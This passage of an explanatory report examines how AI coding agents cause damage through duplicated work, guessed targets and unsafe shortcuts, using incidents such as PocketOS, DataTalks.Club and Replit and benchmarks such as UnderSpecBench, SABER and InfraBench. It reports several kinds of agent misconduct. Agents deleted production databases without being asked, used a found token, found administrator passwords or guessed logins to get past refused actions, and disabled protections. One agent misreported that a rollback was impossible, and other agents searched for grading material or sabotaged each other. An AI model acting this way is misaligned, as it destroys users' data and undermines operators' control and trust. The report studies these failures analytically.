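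Small models were also less likely to repeat a blocked action when the refusal explained what was wrong. The researchers blocked 1,839 unsafe actions by four small models and let the models try again. When the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models repeated the unsafe action 48% of the time. Supplying current data instead reduced this to 27%. The rate fell to 5% when the message also said that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, so frontier models would probably do better, but a precise message takes little effort to provide.

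### Two agents, one task

Agents can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. In an example from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two coding agents submitted the same change to libexpat, a library that reads XML files, about two minutes apart. They shared a log of attempts, but one had looked at it only at the start of its session. That agent later posted a note to claim its next piece of work, but the two overlapped again.

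Copies of one model are particularly likely to collide because they tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their Git branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

In production, agents may create duplicate resources. For example, two agents notice an outage, search for a support ticket, find none and each open one. They can also each create a server when only one is needed, and the company then pays for both. A version check can't prevent this because there is no earlier version to compare. The service has to create the item only if it doesn't already exist. A database can do this with a uniqueness rule, and S3 can refuse an upload if the name is already in use. Both work only if the agents choose the same name, such as "outage-2026-10-07".

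Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a supervisor could reduce repeated work. They had six agents add type annotations, which label the kind of data each part of a program handles, to a large Python codebase. The agents could claim work by messaging each other, and in one of the two setups a supervisor also read their LogAct logs from time to time and sent them useful information. The supervised team completed 17% more files than the unsupervised team in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens, or about half as many tokens per file.

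Only part of this gain came from preventing repeated work. At the start, the supervisor also passed on solutions to setup problems that each agent would otherwise have solved alone. The researchers don't separate the two effects or say how many times they ran the experiment. The agents were also annotating code files, and annotating a file twice mostly wastes tokens. But if two agents bill the same customer, the customer pays twice, and a supervisor that checks only occasionally may notice too late.

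### Locks, claims and divided data when an agent crashes

Suppose two agents share the job of moving 1,000 attachments to S3. They can use locks, claim tasks from a list or divide the records between them. Each method has a different problem if an agent crashes.

| Method | How it works | What a crash can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Only the holder may change the data, and the others wait | A lock that nobody releases, so the others keep waiting |
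| Task claim | A shared list shows which agent has taken which task | A task that looks taken but that nobody is doing |
| Division | One agent gets records 1–500 and the other gets 501–1,000 | Half the records untouched, while the other agent correctly reports that its half is done |

Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how agents at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had trouble using locks on a shared file. Agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them or failed while holding them. Some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Conditional writes proved simpler and more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks. Cursor therefore had some agents plan and others carry out assigned tasks.

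A lock can expire automatically in case an agent crashes, but it may then also expire while a slow agent is still working. Suppose a lock lasts five minutes and agent A thinks for six. Agent B takes over the lock after five minutes, and a minute later agent A writes as if it still held the lock. To prevent this, the system can give each new holder a higher number and have the database refuse writes that carry an earlier holder's number. The harness has to attach the number, for the same reason it has to remember version numbers.

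Locks also don't show whether a task is finished. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) simulated 32 agents that chose from a shared pool of tasks. With locks alone, 64% of completed tasks repeated work another agent had already done, but none did when the agents also had a shared record of finished tasks. These were simple scripted agents, so the percentage may not apply to language models, but any agent can repeat a task if it can't see that someone else has finished it.

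Claims on tasks work better if a program enforces them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents claim tasks by adding files to a shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced one of them to choose another. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by giving each agent a different set of files to test.

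An agent that takes over an abandoned claim first has to work out how far the previous agent got, as after any other crash. If the operator divides the records among the agents in advance, someone also has to notice that an agent has crashed, make sure it can't resume, and then reassign its share.

Dividing the data prevents agents from overwriting each other's records, but they can still act on outdated readings of someone else's, as the canary example shows. Dividing the data also can't resolve contradictory instructions. When Anthropic told three agents to move the same program to three different programming languages, they began to sabotage each other's work.

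## Guessed scope: a command that reaches the wrong system

An agent can change the wrong system even when it works alone, gets every reply on time and never crashes. It sends a valid command, and a service carries it out exactly, but on a database, disk or server that nobody meant to touch.

A command can easily reach the wrong system because many commands don't specify their target. `DELETE FROM attachments` is the same command for a test copy and the live database, and the connection that the harness opened earlier determines which one it deletes from. When a command does specify its target, it may use an identifier such as `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't show who depends on that target. The agent has to work out the missing information from its history, or guess.

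In the attachment job, four conditions could make a guess go wrong:

1. The instruction is unclear. The engineer asks for "the old attachments table" to go, and the database has both an `attachments_old` and an `attachments_2024`.
2. Test and production share a resource. Both copies of the company's software keep files in the same place in S3, so clearing it after a test removes customers' contracts too.
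3. A credential has wider rights than its name suggests. A key labelled "upload" can also delete.
4. A record of what exists is missing. Without a list of the servers that the company runs, the agent can't tell a leftover from a live one.

### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent was working in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

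1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that authorises a program's requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier.

The volume held the production database. Railway deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything else.

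When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. It's weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain an action can produce a plausible story from its history whether or not it's true. The deletion request, which both companies published, is better evidence.

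Accounts differ on what led to the deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident register, attributes it to the agent misreading a routine task. Crane instead says the agent met an obstacle and tried to remove it on its own initiative. Crane was closest to the event, and Railway also says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

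Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offers. Crane had written that every Railway token had this access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread about data another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and quoted the documentation. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced a 48-hour delay for the API.

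At first PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup to restore. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild those bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

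Abdelwahab reports that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any, and the customer's own backups had only appeared to be gone. The "significant data loss" in the OECD's entry therefore describes the weekend, not the final outcome. The recovery still came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption at the rental companies.

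The agent made three errors: it deleted a volume without being asked, used a token that nobody had given it for the task, and didn't check what the volume contained. Two safeguards could have stopped the deletion, though neither would have improved the agent's decision. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been limited to domains, and PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion if the dashboard's delay had applied.

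### DataTalks.Club: the right record at the wrong moment

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site for data engineering courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes an evening he spent working with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases, servers and networks.

Terraform compares configuration files, which describe the resources that should exist, with a state file, which lists the real resources that Terraform manages. `terraform plan` shows the difference between them, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists. The same command can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on which state file is in the folder.

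Grigorev wanted to move a second, smaller website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, the agent ran `plan` and then `apply` on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of any resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool.

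While the agent did this, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It then reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup as planned and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler", since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the agent run the command.

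| State file in the folder | What it lists | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| None, as on the new computer at first | Nothing | Nothing |
| The one from the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The one from the old computer | The course platform | The course platform |

The command deleted the network, the servers, and the database along with its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

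Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the agent deleted the production platform because the correct state file was restored after it decided to clean up and before it ran `destroy`. If it had run the command an hour earlier, it would have removed only the duplicates.

The agent erred when it switched from naming each resource to using a command that took its scope from a file the agent had just replaced. Running `terraform plan -destroy` first would have listed the production database among the items to delete.

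Grigorev takes the blame for the rest. Two projects shared one setup, the state file was stored on a single computer, and nothing protected the database against deletion. In an interview with Rootly, which makes incident-management software, Grigorev also listed a mode that skips permission prompts as a cause.

Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the monthly bill to get a faster answer. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in the console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. As in the PocketOS case, the data survived in a copy that the customer didn't know about and the agent couldn't reach.

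### July 2026: a comparison that erased a database

In the third case, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, had wiped the live database of a personal project (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*, 2026). According to Antipov's Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

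The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure with saved scripts called migrations, each of which makes one change. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. This command can erase data, even though it sounds like it only reads. Prisma sometimes needs a scratch database, called a shadow database, for the comparison. It erases the shadow database and runs the migrations there from the beginning to see what structure they produce. The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

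Prisma erased all 22 tables and then rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of migrations. Twenty tables came back without their original contents. The other two, which had held blog posts and API keys, didn't come back because the old migrations didn't include them. The site lost its user records, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools.

A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources and rebuilt some of the rest.

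The agent's mistake was one wrong value in a command. If the agent had been able to reach only a test database, the same mistake would have erased only test data. The outdated migrations made the repair harder, but they were there before the agent started.

The only source for this account is a Reddit post by the developer. The mechanism is credible because Prisma erases the shadow database by design, and the company describes a similar loss. In Prisma's example, a request to add one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The agent didn't have to choose the wrong address, because the project's settings file already pointed at production.

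### Measuring the guesses

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents guess and why, which three incidents can't show. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a test release or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation.

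They worded each task in 32 ways while the system and the correct action stayed the same. The wordings varied three kinds of information:

- The intended action, at four levels. The clearest wording states it in full, and the others remove context and add hints of a production setting.
- The target, also at four levels. The clearest wording gives a unique name, and the vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
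- The blast radius, meaning how far a mistake would spread. One wording places the task in a contained setting and the other in a shared or production setting, where nobody could undo a mistake.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings and 2,208 prompts. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action, touched the wrong object, or done more than the task required. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action and did nothing else. The agents did not have to ask permission before acting.

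| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs in which it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

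"Overstepped" covers both wrong targets and excessive scope. The agents overstepped in 27–46% of all runs. The paper's summary gives a violation rate of 55.8–67.8% "of runs", but counts only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek V4 overstepped most often overall, but only because it acted most often; when it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than the others.

Prompts that did not clearly identify the target did by far the most harm. When the prompt named the object uniquely, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest reference, 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target, yet the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, down only slightly from 70.9%. An unclear intention did less harm, lowering the share of safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

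Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would have spread to other people (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). The share of safe actions was also about the same (43.0% and 42.4%). Agents asked more questions when they didn't know which object the user meant, but not when a mistake would have been more dangerous.

The harness affected how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier. Still, the Codex configuration had the highest share of bad actions when it did act, so an agent that often asks isn't necessarily careful when it doesn't.

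The agents also affected more than the target more often when a task involved shared systems such as traffic routing, alerts or capacity. This happened in 60–77% of runs, compared with 14–38% for other tasks. It is an easy mistake to make in shared systems because changing one alert, for example, may mean editing a file that controls all of them.

The overall rates depend heavily on the test's design. Three quarters of the prompts leave the target at least partly unclear, while real users may be unclear less often, and only one action per task counts as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and frontier models may ask for clarification more often or guess better. The comparisons between wordings are more reliable because only the wording changed. They give users an easy remedy, which is to write the full name of the thing to change.

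### What decides the damage in a database

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked whether the damage from a wrong guess depends mostly on the model, on a guard in front of the database, or on the database system itself. They make a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and disclose this as a possible conflict of interest.

The experiment used an invented shop with production and staging data, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record disappeared or changed without justification, and the database's own recovery features couldn't restore it.

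The first part of the study used scripts instead of a model to apply 22 typical mistakes to four database systems (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). Of the 21 mistakes that could be compared, only one had a different outcome depending on the system. In that case, the script opened a transaction, dropped a table and rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before they drop a table, so the rollback couldn't restore it. No system could undo a mistake once it was committed.

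The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the backup that each system's documentation recommends. None caused permanent loss, compared with 15 to 18 per system before. This was an ideal case because nobody had written new data between the backup and the mistake, so restoring the backup erased no later work.

In one scripted mistake, a cleanup meant for staging ran on production. Neither of the study's two safeguards stopped it: an account with reduced rights, which couldn't drop tables, and a filter that blocked commands matching a list of dangerous patterns. The cleanup used ordinary deletions, which the account needed for its normal work, so only the target distinguished it from a legitimate command.

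In the second part, agents running on four small open models worked on nine database systems. The tasks included cleaning up staging, freeing disk space and repairing a failing report. The table shows the share of each system's 432 trials that ended in permanent loss. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Database system | Any protected records lost | Original records lost | Original records lost, reduced rights |
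|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | about 6% | no user accounts |

Agents were no more careful with Cassandra. They destroyed protected records in 62 trials, but the researchers reversed every loss because Cassandra takes a snapshot by default before it empties or drops a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for only eight minutes. The researchers attempted recovery within seconds, so a company that noticed the loss the next morning would fare worse with ClickHouse than the results table suggests.

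In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only the backup copy. Most of these losses came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. The agents followed an instruction that, as in UnderSpecBench, left out a necessary detail.

The clearest example of a wrong target comes from Valkey, which numbers its databases and starts every connection in database 0. The researchers had put production there and staging in database 1, and told the agents so. In 23 trials, the agent meant to empty staging but emptied production because it didn't switch to database 1 first. In 15 more, it used a command that empties every database at once. If staging had been in database 0, failing to switch would have deleted only test data. The high rate for Valkey is therefore partly due to the researchers' layout, but a real company could easily have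 the same one.

Restricting the agents' accounts eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, because the agents had mostly used commands that the restricted accounts couldn't run. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL and MySQL, where most losses came from deletions that the accounts still allowed. In some of these trials, the agent tried to empty a whole table, was refused, and then deleted rows from it instead. However, about half of the loss on PostgreSQL and a third on MySQL doesn't reflect ordinary work, because it came from a task in which the researchers had planted a malicious instruction in the data.

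The trials with reduced rights also reproduced part of the PocketOS incident. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the production tables. It appeared in an agent's results in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of them, mostly to complete a requested change that its own account couldn't make. In the one task designed to test this, no agent found the password, but in 127 of 288 trials the agent tried to log in under guessed administrator names, and the database rejected every attempt.

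With default settings, permanent loss ranged from 0% to 15.5% across database systems and from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models. The data don't show that either the system or the model matters more. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so their rates are weak evidence about the models in the three incidents. The researchers also added many of the comparisons, including the one for original records, after seeing the first results. How each database system behaves after a drop or a rollback doesn't depend on the model, so those findings apply to other models too.

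The study doesn't cover the hosting and cloud services through which agents deleted the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club databases. PostgreSQL's transactions and Cassandra's snapshots offer no protection when someone deletes the disk they are stored on.

### People do this too

People were deleting the wrong database long before agents existed. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code repositories, was trying to repair a standby database server. The engineer meant to empty its data folder but ran the delete command on the main server instead, and stopped it after a second or two, when most of the roughly 300 gigabytes were gone. GitLab then found that its regular backups weren't working. It recovered from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier, and lost the changes made since then. Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on this incident.

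Large providers make such mistakes too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund with $124 billion in assets. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

The objection is right about the conditions. GitLab's engineer had two similar servers, full rights on both and an untested backup. An engineer with Crane's token could have sent the same request to Railway, and it would have taken the same nine seconds. The same safeguards protect a company from both mistakes.

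Agents differ more from people in how they reach the mistake. GitLab's engineer had a reason to delete a folder but picked the wrong machine. Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and it searched for an access token. A person might do that too, but an employee usually knows that a token in someone else's file isn't theirs to use, and could lose their job for using it.

Abdelwahab argues that agents also lack a sense of how far damage could spread, and that they tend to keep going after a mistake, while a person stops and asks for help. UnderSpecBench supports the first claim, since the agents it tested hardly reacted to the word "production" or its equivalents. But nobody gave people the same prompts, so the size of the difference between agents and people is unknown. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The July agent, for example, stopped within minutes and reported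 the damage without being asked. Abdelwahab works for a company whose API deleted a customer's database without requiring confirmation, and so has an interest in blaming the loss on how agents behave.

A clearer difference is that many safeguards are designed for human users. Railway's dashboard asked for confirmation and gave users 48 hours to change their minds, because people click on the wrong thing. Its API did neither, because it was built for scripts that someone had written and tested in advance. An agent also uses the API, but it improvises its commands, so they run without the dashboard's safeguards or any prior testing.

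An agent's judgment is sometimes better than its user's. Claude's advice to keep the two projects separate was better than Grigorev's decision to combine them, and following it would probably have saved the course platform. An agent can also check the database name before every command, which a tired engineer won't do, but it has to be told to, or the harness has to run the check.

Requiring a person to approve commands helps less than it might seem. Grigorev read the agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy` and found it reasonable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of fatigue. Many of those approvals are surely correct. But an engineer approving a command can overlook that it names the wrong system, because they didn't have to choose the system themselves.

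## Unsafe shortcuts: when the slow procedure is dropped

An agent takes an unsafe shortcut when it replaces a slow, safe procedure with a faster route to the visible goal, leaving out a check, a backup, a permission or a waiting period. This can do harm even when the agent has the right table and a clear instruction, and the safe procedure is written down or easy to work out.

A faster method isn't necessarily unsafe. For example, an agent can upload ten files at a time instead of one without giving up any protection. If an agent skips a check it had no way of knowing about, it has made a mistake, but it hasn't dropped a procedure.

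The definition doesn't depend on motive either. An agent may skip the backup because it takes an hour, because the agent misread the task, or because it never opened the file that mentions backups. The commands it sends can be identical in each case, so you can usually tell from a log which step is missing but not why.

### Two ways to finish the attachment job

Suppose the company has a written procedure for moving its 1,000 attachments to S3:

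1. Copy 100 files.
2. Compute a checksum for each copy and compare it with the original's.
3. Update the 100 pointers, then start the next batch.
4. Keep all the originals in the table for 30 days before deleting them.

The shortcut is to copy all 1,000 files, update every pointer and empty the table the same afternoon. By evening this looks better than the safe procedure, because the table is already smaller, as the engineer wanted, while the safe procedure would not yet have freed any space.

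Suppose a fault in the upload script cut 12 large files short without an error message. Each step the shortcut skipped would have limited the damage.

| Step left out | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Batches of 100 | Confined a fault in the script to the first few files, if a check caught it there |
| Checksums | Revealed the short files while the originals still existed |
| 30-day wait | Let the engineer restore a contract that a customer couldn't open in the second week |

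With the shortcut, the company learns of the fault when a customer opens one of the 12 files, after the originals are gone. If the upload had worked, the shortcut would have done no harm, and the company would have had its smaller table a month earlier. Such shortcuts probably work most of the time, which makes the habit hard to break.

### What the shortcut saves

Some invented numbers show the trade-off for the operator. Say the safe procedure takes three extra hours of an engineer's time, worth $300, and losing customers' contracts would cost the company $500,000. The shortcut breaks even when

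*p* × $500,000 = $300, so *p* = 0.0006,

where *p* is the chance that the shortcut causes the loss. That's 0.06%, or about one job in 1,700. If the real chance is 1%, each shortcut saves $300 and costs $5,000 on average. Even the break-even figure is too generous for a small company that couldn't survive a $500,000 loss.

The operator can't easily learn the real chance of a loss from experience. If it is 1%, about 17 times the break-even figure, 100 shortcuts in a row still have a 37% chance of doing no harm. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.06%, the operator would need about 5,000 jobs without a loss. The accounts also show the $300 every time but never show the losses that careful jobs avoided.

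### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. According to Kaya and colleagues' summary of his account, the agent deleted the application's production database anyway and said that a rollback was impossible, though Replit's rollback feature later restored the data.

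Half of this incident fits the definition well. Lemkin had stated the safe procedure, which was the freeze, and the agent acted without permission. The freeze was only an instruction, since the agent could still write to the production database.

It's harder to say what the deletion was a shortcut to, since it brought Lemkin no closer to a finished application. In messages that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but that is no better evidence of its motive than the PocketOS agent's "confession". The agent acted without permission, and its motive is unknown.

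### Kiro: delete and recreate

In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud went down in one of the company's regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to the newspaper, the agent chose to delete the environment it was working on and recreate it.

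Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation and blamed user error, saying that misconfigured access settings had given the engineer wider permissions than expected. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for production access.

Deleting and recreating an environment is a typical shortcut because it can remove a fault without anyone finding the cause. The outage therefore resembles an unsafe shortcut, but the public facts don't establish that it was one. It's unclear from either account what slower repair was available or whether anyone had asked for one. And if Amazon didn't require peer review at the time, the agent didn't skip it.

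Amazon's reply and the newspaper's report can also both be true. The access settings explain why the agent was able to delete a working environment, but not why it would choose to, which matters even to engineers whose settings are correct.

### What agents do when a shortcut is open

To measure how often agents take the unsafe route, researchers have to build situations that also offer a safe one. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and judged each run by the commands the agent sent and the state it left behind.

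Two groups of tasks are relevant to unsafe shortcuts. In 186 tasks, the request was reasonable and nobody had planted anything malicious, but the agent could choose between a safe method and a risky one, such as resetting a whole database when a small, targeted change would do. In another 241, the request also looked reasonable, but a README file, code comment or configuration file showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. The remaining 289 tasks contained planted malicious instructions, so they test resistance to attack more than performance on ordinary work.

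The table shows the share of runs with a harmful action. It leaves out runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused when a safe method was available.

| Model | Risky method available | Warning in the project |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 68.3% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in both columns, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest. The models differed much more in how they handled warnings than in how they chose between methods.

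These rates are far higher than anyone should expect in daily use. Hu and colleagues kept only tasks in which an unsafe action was possible and detectable, and a run could count as harmful even if the agent only recommended the action. A language model also reviewed the runs and could add violations that the fixed rules had missed, but it couldn't remove any. The sandboxes didn't reproduce a company's access controls, which might have blocked some of the harmful commands. The result doesn't seem to depend on the harness. When the researchers repeated 100 tasks in three harnesses, the average rate across all types of task stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

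The study provides less evidence about motive. Across all three groups of tasks, the researchers attributed 47.7% of harmful runs to misunderstanding the task, 25.4% to following a planted instruction and 25.1% to complying with a harmful operation. If these labels are right, much of the harm came from agents that misunderstood the task and so did not weigh a safe method against a quick one. The 82.5% figure is also ambiguous about motive, because it combines agents that read the warning and went ahead with agents that never opened the file.

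DBA-Bench, the benchmark of repairs to live PostgreSQL databases, counts a safe pass only when the agent fixes the fault without breaking the safety rules. The best automated system safely passed 17.9% of the 106 fault scenarios. That score doesn't show how often it took a shortcut, because the system could also miss a safe pass by leaving the fault in place.

### InfraBench: few flagged actions, many missing steps

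*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsafe actions in tasks that weren't designed to tempt agents into them. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 infrastructure jobs, such as restoring power to a server, setting up a storage cluster and recovering a damaged database. Each combination had three attempts per job. Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%, and the best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

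A language model then reviewed the recorded commands for risky actions. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, in 16 of the 515 attempts that had logs.

| Category | Flagged commands |
|---|---|
| Looking for grading material | 22 |
| Destructive changes to files | 3 |
| Switching off a safety protection | 2 |

Most of these commands couldn't have damaged a production system. The 22 in the first row were shortcuts to a good score, and 19 of them were on a single job.

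The other five are clearer cases of the failure. Some agents deleted live data they were supposed to reconcile, or wiped a machine so that it would rejoin its cluster. Others switched off a protection across a seven-machine deployment because one rule was in the way. A safer method was evidently available, since other attempts at the same job dealt with that rule more narrowly.

InfraBench found five dangerous commands in 16,511, a far smaller share than the rates in SABER, but the two papers counted different things. SABER counted whole runs on tasks that contained a trap, while InfraBench counted single commands, most of which only inspected the system. The InfraBench count is also a minimum, because about a fifth of the 648 attempts had no log and the researchers can't confirm that the reviewer examined every unflagged command.

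The state of the systems afterwards reveals many more missing steps:

| What the check tested | Passed |
|---|---|
| The repair works now | 91.5% |
| It survives a restart or a reload of the settings | 80.9% |
| The agent cleaned up afterwards | 38.9% |

The low cleanup figure comes from only two jobs. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents often got the data service running again, but the marker for an open incident was still there in 53 of 54 checks. The check doesn't show whether an agent knew about the marker and dropped the step of removing it, or did incomplete work because it never thought of the marker.

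The same problem arises when agents skip a backup. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent opened the damaged database in at least one attempt before saving a copy of its recovery log. Opening the database can trigger an automatic cleanup that discards the data the repair needs. Copying the log first is an ordinary precaution that probably takes seconds, so the agents probably didn't skip it to save time. They may not have known that opening the database could change it.

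### Why an agent might skip the safe step

Researchers and engineers have several explanations for unsafe shortcuts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported one is that agents treat a blocked step as an obstacle to get around. In 24 of Kaya and colleagues' trials, the agent used the administrator's password it had come across. In 23 of those, the database had already refused something the agent tried. When the task was to free disk space, agents that weren't allowed to drop or empty a table went on to delete rows from it in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

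This evidence is stronger than a missing step alone, because the agent was refused first and then worked around the refusal. The PocketOS agent followed the same pattern when it searched for a token after a credential error. But the models in the experiment were small, and a refusal is ambiguous. In a code repository, an error message usually means that the method was wrong, and a good agent tries another. When a database denies permission, someone may have decided that the change shouldn't happen at all. An agent usually can't tell from the error message which is the case.

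Another explanation is that safety instructions drop out of a long session. Codex shortens the history in long sessions, and if the shortened version omits "change nothing until Monday", that instruction is no longer in the model's input. This could happen in any session that runs for hours, but the studies here don't measure how often it does.

Kaya and colleagues included a code freeze among their tasks, and the agents lost no protected records in 324 trials. This was a much easier situation than the Replit incident, because the freeze and the request came in the same short prompt and the request was only to count cancelled orders. On two ordinary reading tasks with no freeze, agents lost protected records in only one of 648 trials, and a fault in the test equipment probably caused that loss. The result shows that small models can count rows without deleting them, but the study did not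 test a freeze that blocked something the agent had to do.

Time limits might also push agents towards faster routes. Gao and colleagues typically allowed 30 minutes per attempt, and Kaya and colleagues allowed ten minutes and 15 model turns. But neither team varied the limit, so their results can't show whether agents with more time take more care. A bigger allowance alone may not help much. In InfraBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest estimated cost, about $194, and scored 72.1%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% for about $58.

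The attachment procedure includes a 30-day wait, which is much longer than any reasonable time limit for an agent's session, so someone has to schedule the deletion or start another session later. Within a single session, the agent can make the table smaller only by skipping the wait. An engineer who asks for "the whole job" today therefore rules out the safe procedure, perhaps without noticing.

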